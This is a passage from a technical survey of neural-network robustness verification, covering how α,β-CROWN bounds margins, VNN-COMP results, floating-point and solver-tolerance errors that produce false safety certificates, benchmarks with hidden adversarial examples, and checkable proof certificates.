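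Adversarial training also made verification harder. On the smaller network, the number of timeouts rose from 3 to 209 with FGSM and to 178 with PGD. Larger radii should have this effect, but Carlini and colleagues had found the opposite with Reluplex.

### How α,β-CROWN proves a ball safe

BaB could not handle most of the convolutional networks, so Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for these and for all the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks. This verifier has won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2021. It combines bound propagation, which passes linear bounds through the layers, with branch and bound, as its developers explain in the competition report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

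Like POPQORN, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing activation functions with straight lines until it has a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the input. It replaces an undecided ReLU with the upper edge of the triangle described earlier if the ReLU's weight in the margin is negative, and with a line that stays below the ReLU's graph if the weight is positive. For L-infinity distance, the minimum of the final linear function over the ball is its value at the centre minus the radius times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

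The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. For example, the margin 0.1 − x + 2·ReLU(x) equals 0.1 + |x|, so it is never below 0.1. Replacing ReLU(x) with αx gives the lower bound 0.1 + (2α − 1)x. On the ball of radius 0.25 around zero, the minimum of this bound is −0.15 if α is 0 or 1, which doesn't prove that the ball is safe. If α is 0.5, the minimum is 0.1, which is the true minimum of the margin. The verifier finds good slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. It can stop at any time because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

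If the bound is still below zero, the verifier splits an undecided ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case. In the example, the "off" case has the margin 0.1 − x and the condition x ≤ 0. The formula for the minimum over the ball leaves out this condition and gives −0.15, at x = 0.25. To include the condition, the verifier adds βx to the margin, where β ≥ 0. Since x is never positive in this case, the added term can't raise the margin, so the new minimum is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the bound is 0.1 − x + x = 0.1, so the case is safe. Gradient ascent also finds β, so the verifier doesn't need to solve a linear program for each case.

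Almost all of this work is matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. The developers have also added support for activation functions other than ReLU, and cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the bounds. For smaller networks, they combine the bounds with the kind of mixed-integer program MIPVerify uses.

### Where the search for the maximum failed

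Bosman and colleagues went back to plain binary search for α,β-CROWN because they had no reliable way to stop a query on one graphics processor when another finished. On convolutional MNIST networks, 73% to 100% of the searches on test images ended with a gap between the proved radius and the upper bound on the true radius. The average gap for each network ranged from 0.006 to 0.053. The largest average was on an adversarially trained network whose mean proved radius was 0.133, so its true mean could be up to 40% higher.

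The results were worse on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. Bosman and colleagues took 100 training and 100 test images from each and used radii spaced 1/255 apart. The table gives results for correctly classified test images. "No answer" means every query for the image failed.

| Network | Training | No answer | Gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | ordinary | 30% | 44% | 0.008 |
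| CIFAR-10, fully connected | PGD | 62% | 30% | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | ordinary | 22% | 39% | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | PGD | 47% | 51% | 0.046 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | ordinary | 0% | 63% | 0.010 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | PGD | 0% | 85% | 0.029 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | ordinary | 0% | 85% | 0.016 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0.048 |

For the convolutional GTSRB networks, the largest radius proved safe was usually zero. Bosman and colleagues concluded that the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB distributions were too uncertain to support general statements.

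More time would not necessarily have helped. Every failed query on the fully connected GTSRB networks had used up its hour, but no query on the convolutional ones timed out. Their failures were all errors, and the average query lasted less than half a minute. Errors also far outnumbered timeouts on CIFAR-10. Bosman and colleagues attribute the failures to both time and memory limits, and their graphics processors had only 11 GB of memory each. The results for convolutional networks may therefore reflect that hardware more than the limits of what an hour of computation can prove.

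An attack can still give an upper bound on the radii when the verifier fails. The convolutional CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training classified 65.0% of test images correctly, but only 3.0% after a PGD attack with a radius of 4/255. About 95% of the images it classified correctly therefore have a maximum safe radius of at most 0.016. The verifier's average lower bound on the radius for this network was zero to three decimal places.

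### How large a network verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP has more recent results, from graphics processors with up to 24 GB of memory. Each task is a yes-or-no query about a fixed region of inputs, with a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 queries in the main track that year. In 2026, it solved 3,164 out of 3,373, or 94%. The totals are not directly comparable, because the main track grew from 16 sets of queries to 24. Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

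The 94% depends heavily on small networks. Nearly a third of the queries concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Its results varied much more on other networks:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
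| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

VGG-16, a photograph classifier, was the largest network in both years. Its 18 queries range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image, and Ladner and colleagues don't give the number of each, so α,β-CROWN's perfect score doesn't mean it can verify balls of a useful size around any photograph. The image generators are also large, but only five inputs vary. The vision transformers are tiny by current standards, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their queries unanswered.

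The organisers of three of these sets (the transformers and the two sets of residual networks) had removed images that a basic version of the method could prove safe, so the scores understate how many ordinary test images the verifier can handle. A separate experiment in the same report avoids this selection. It ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Only 5% of the 60,000 queries timed out, although 14% did on one network.

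These figures don't measure the share of images for which a verifier could find the maximum safe radius. A fixed radius may be far above an image's maximum, where an attack quickly finds an adversarial example, or far below it, where simple bounds prove the ball safe. A search for the maximum must end with queries just above and just below it, and Bosman and colleagues found that failures were concentrated there. They narrowed the range containing the maximum to 0.002 for most images only on fully connected MNIST networks with up to about 3,000 ReLUs. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with about 6,000 ReLUs, most searches failed or left a wider range. They used an earlier version of α,β-CROWN and less memory than the 2026 competitors, so current verifiers may handle larger networks, but the competition doesn't test this.

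## When a proved radius is wrong

A verifier can finish and report a wrong radius because of rounding, solver tolerances or a bug. The user may then not realize that the radius is uncertain, as they would if the verifier had run out of time. A radius that is correct for real-valued inputs may also be too small for digital images, whose pixels take only 256 values.

### Rounding at margin zero

The proofs described so far mostly concern networks that calculate with real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, so adding 0.00000004 to 1 gives 1 again. Suppose a margin is the sum of four terms, and two computers add them in different orders:

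((1 + 0.00000004) − 1) − 0.00000003 = −0.00000003

((1 − 1) + 0.00000004) − 0.00000003 = 0.00000001

The second answer is correct. The first computer loses the small term and gets a negative margin, so it misclassifies the input. The order in which the terms are added depends on the software and the processor, and a parallel computer may change it from one run to the next.

Rounding can also make a function decrease where it should increase. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003.

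An error of this size makes no difference to an input with a margin of 0.3. But a search for the maximum safe radius ends at the nearest adversarial example, which lies on the boundary, where the margin is normally exactly zero. Even the smallest error can then determine the computed class. A check at a fixed radius is less vulnerable because it usually has some margin to spare.

Rounding usually changes the distance very little. An error in the margin moves the boundary by roughly that error divided by the slope. In the one-input network, the slope at −0.3 is 10, so an error of 0.0000001 moves the boundary by 0.00000001. Rounding therefore matters most when a network magnifies the rounding error or runs in a less precise format.

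### Verified networks that failed when run

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify on 32 MNIST images and 32 CIFAR-10 images for which the smallest margin in the ball was barely above zero. They ran the networks with five standard ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method, 66 of them from CIFAR-10, they found a misclassified image inside a ball that MIPVerify had declared safe. With the fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, this happened for 32 of the 64 images.

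Ordinary test images would fail much less often, because Jia and Rinard chose theirs to be close to the limit. The incomplete verifier CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on, did not wrongly certify any of the MNIST images in this test. It proved 29 of the 32 original images safe but none of the modified ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove safety with so little margin.

Loose bounds don't always give this protection. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the certifier written in Dafny, which uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof but assumes that the network doesn't round. On three networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.009.

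Those radii are far below the standard ones for these networks, which are between 0.141 and 0.3. At the standard radii, Murray searched for 8-bit images that disproved the certificates of ordinary test images and found none. The search did find some after Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the certificates were false. The search could have missed other false certificates, so the true numbers may be higher.

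*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger error, also produced with a deliberately manipulated network. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of MNIST test images were unsafe at radius 0.1, when in fact all of them were. In simpler tests of three solvers, the same weakness affected all three.

Zombori and colleagues also found that changing every weight by a tiny random amount before verification defends against this particular manipulation. Changes of up to one part in a billion left the accuracy the same, and MIPVerify then found the hidden behaviour on 98.3% of the test images. About half of such changes disable the hidden behaviour instead, so they suggest approving the changed network rather than the original. They expect other numerical attacks to be possible. A fully reliable proof would have to include the order of every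 operation, and would then hold only for one implementation.

### Solver tolerances

Solvers also calculate with rounded numbers, so they accept solutions that violate a constraint slightly. By default, Gurobi lets a yes-or-no variable differ from a whole number by up to 0.00001. The effect depends on how the program represents the network. In the mixed-integer program for the one-input network, the constraint y_2 ≤ 0.2·a_2 should keep the second ReLU's output at zero when a_2 = 0. If a_2 is 0.00001 instead, the output can reach 0.000002, which lowers the margin by only 0.00002.

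Cheng and colleagues used M = 10,000 in one of their experiments. With that value in place of the separate bounds, the output can reach 0.1 and lower the margin by 1. The solver could then return the original input as an adversarial example at distance zero, although the input's true margin is 0.8. Tight bounds therefore make a mixed-integer program more accurate as well as faster to solve.

That mistake makes the radius too small, and running the network on the returned input reveals the error. Tolerances can also make the radius too large. A solver accepts as optimal a solution that narrowly fails the optimality test, so its lower bound may be slightly too high. The solver may then discard a branch that contains the nearest adversarial example.

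In competitions, a tolerance can make contradictory answers both count as correct. On the ball of radius 0.29999, the one-input network's smallest margin is 0.0001, so the ball is safe. If the rules allow an error of 0.0001 in the output, x = −0.29999 also counts as an adversarial example. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier editions of VNN-COMP had this problem.

The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the requirement by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the example doesn't count as evidence against a tool that proved the region safe. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so using a fixed version makes the verdict repeatable but doesn't show which answer is mathematically correct.

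### Pixel values between two grey levels

Most verifiers treat pixel values as continuous, but an 8-bit image stores them in steps of 1/255. Suppose the input of the one-input network is the change in one pixel of such an image. The nearest adversarial example, −0.3, is 76.5 steps away, so no 8-bit image can contain it. The margin falls from about 0.02 at 76 steps to about −0.02 at 77 steps, so the radius over 8-bit images is 77/255, or about 0.302.

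A radius proved for real-valued inputs is also safe for 8-bit images, because they are a subset of those inputs. For L-infinity distance, we can also round the radius up to the next multiple of 1/255, since any two 8-bit images differ by a multiple of 1/255. For a CIFAR-10 image with a radius of 0.005, or about 1.3/255, rounding up gives 2/255, or about 0.0078, an increase of more than half.

Even that is only a lower bound, because with many pixels the real-valued ball of radius two steps may contain an adversarial example while every 8-bit image in it is safe. A mixed-integer program could find the exact answer by restricting each pixel value to whole steps, but a CIFAR-10 image would need 3,072 additional integer variables.

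Rounding causes the same difficulty for attacks, because converting an adversarial example to 8 bits can move it back across the boundary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, handles this by rounding the result and, if necessary, changing one pixel at a time to restore its quality. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) examines 35 methods in theory and 20 tools in practice, and warns that rounding can make an attack fail altogether. Before comparing an attack's distance with an exact one, we therefore need to know whether both were computed over the same set of allowed pixel values.

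### Hidden adversarial examples as a test for verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some wrong answers come from ordinary bugs. Such bugs are hard to detect when a verifier declares a ball safe and no other tool can find an adversarial example in it. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that every ball in a set of vision-transformer queries was safe. The organisers later found that its results were unsound.

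Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, first titled *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, therefore trained networks with adversarial examples that they knew about and attacks could not find. A verifier that declares such a ball safe must have a bug. They built each test in four steps:

1. Choose a random input, a class and an L-infinity ball around the input.
2. Choose a point close to a corner of the ball, where every coordinate has changed by at least 98% of the radius, and give it a different class.
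3. Train the network to misclassify this point while classifying the points that a PGD attack finds correctly.
4. Discard the test if AutoAttack, or a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, finds an adversarial example.

The two training goals conflict, so ordinary adversarial training produced no hidden examples. Zhou and colleagues therefore stopped rewarding the wrong class once its score led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the example easier to find. They also trained on the attack's results from the last 300 rounds instead of only the latest one, so that later training didn't undo earlier corrections.

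This gave 206 hidden examples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, the hidden examples were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary. An attack has to hit a very small region to find one. The benchmark caught three verifiers:

| Verifier | Type of network | Hidden examples missed in a "safe" verdict | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
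| α,β-CROWN | average pooling | up to 10 of 10 | wrong assumption in a shared library |
| NeuralSAT | average pooling | up to 10 of 10 | same library |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh, vision transformer | 29 of 30 | unknown |

Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its mean. The shared library, auto_LiRPA, assumed that these windows never overlap and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspected that its connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver was at fault, but did not find the exact cause. Marabou's 2024 version passed the tanh test but does not support the transformers.

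No verifier failed on the plain fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, the kind used for most exact radii, but the test would miss many smaller bugs. When Zhou and colleagues deliberately shrank the ball and the verifiers' internal ranges, no verifier wrongly declared a ball safe until the reduction was at least 26%. The hidden example is already outside the ball after a reduction of just over 2%, so below 26% the verifiers probably couldn't finish their proofs within the 100-second limit. A bug that made every range 10% too narrow could pass the benchmark and still noticeably inflate a radius.

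Hidden examples also become easier to find as verifiers improve. In the 2026 competition's version of the benchmark, Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in 45 of 60 balls, proved 14 safe and received one penalty. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. A penalty can mean either a false proof or a missing counterexample, so the number of penalties isn't a direct count of bugs.

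The problem from 2023 remains. On the same set of transformer queries in 2026, a tool called ACT declared all 200 balls safe, while α,β-CROWN declared only 123 safe and no tool found a counterexample. ACT may be right, but the competition has no independent way to check.

### Running the example and rounding outwards

The quickest check is to run the network once on the adversarial example that the verifier returns. This confirms the upper bound on the radius, provided that the run uses the same arithmetic as the deployed network. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible without the original hardware. It exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA GPUs on a CPU, including the order of addition.

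An example on the boundary may fail this check because of rounding alone. We can avoid that by searching for a slightly negative margin instead of zero. In the one-input network, requiring a margin of −0.001 moves the example from −0.3 to −0.3001, which increases its distance by only 0.0001.

The lower bound on the radius is harder to protect. Jia and Rinard point out that proving a radius of 0.1 safe and claiming only 0.09999 guarantees nothing without a proved limit on the rounding error. Outward rounding provides this limit for the verifier's own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To cover the network's calculations too, the bounds must include every rounding error that could occur in them.

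Accounting for rounding can make a verifier much less precise. Murray found that the verifier GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on most of the tested networks when it accounted for 32-bit rounding. Murray's own method calculates the largest possible rounding error anywhere in the ball and requires the margin to exceed the usual Lipschitz limit by that much. It takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements in a more precise format recover most of those lost. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but not the Python program that implements it.

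Verifying the network's actual code would account for rounding automatically. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools answered correctly for 11% and incorrectly for 3%. Another option is to restrict the network to coarse steps, so that rounding its results to the nearest step removes all numerical error. Jia and Rinard note that this makes exact verification possible, but training such networks to be robust is less studied.

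### Proof certificates

A verifier can also output a proof that a separate program can check. The checker is much simpler than the verifier, and it's the only part that has to be correct. To prove a ball safe, the verifier can output multipliers that combine its constraints into a contradiction.

On the ball of radius 0.25, suppose the one-input network had an input with a margin of at most zero. That input would satisfy all of these constraints:

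| Constraint | Source | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −2y_1 − 10y_2 ≤ −1 | margin at most zero | 1 |
| y_1 − 0.7x ≤ 0.175 | upper edge of the first ReLU's triangle | 2 |
| y_2 + 0.1x ≤ 0.025 | upper edge of the second ReLU's triangle | 10 |
| x ≤ 0.25 | edge of the ball | 0.4 |

If we multiply each constraint by its multiplier and add the results, every variable cancels and leaves 0 ≤ −0.3, which is impossible, so the ball is safe. The checker only has to confirm that the constraints are valid, that no multiplier is negative and that the sum is a contradiction. It can do this with exact fractions, so a rounding error in the solver can't make a false proof pass. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) and *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) both present checkers of this kind.

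If the verifier has to split ReLUs, each case needs its own multipliers, and the checker also confirms that no case is missing. Such proofs can become very long with as many splits as Reluplex needed on ACAS Xu. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds that they use a lot of memory and that verifiers have to switch off some optimisations to produce them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88% by removing unnecessary steps.

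The checker can have bugs too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou itself, and recommends a separate checker that has been proved correct. *PICID* (2025) reports only one known checker of this kind, which lacked basic optimisations and could handle only small networks. PICID instead produces proofs in Alethe, a standard format that existing checkers can read. *TorchLean* (2026) defines networks and certificate checkers together in the proof assistant Lean, so the proof and the program refer to the same network.

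VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates for safe balls, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. A certificate like the one above applies only to the network in exact arithmetic. It proves a margin of at least 0.3 on the ball of radius 0.25, which leaves plenty of room for rounding. At a radius of 0.2999999, the margin is only 0.000001, and the certificate holds for the deployed network only if the network's rounding error is provably smaller.
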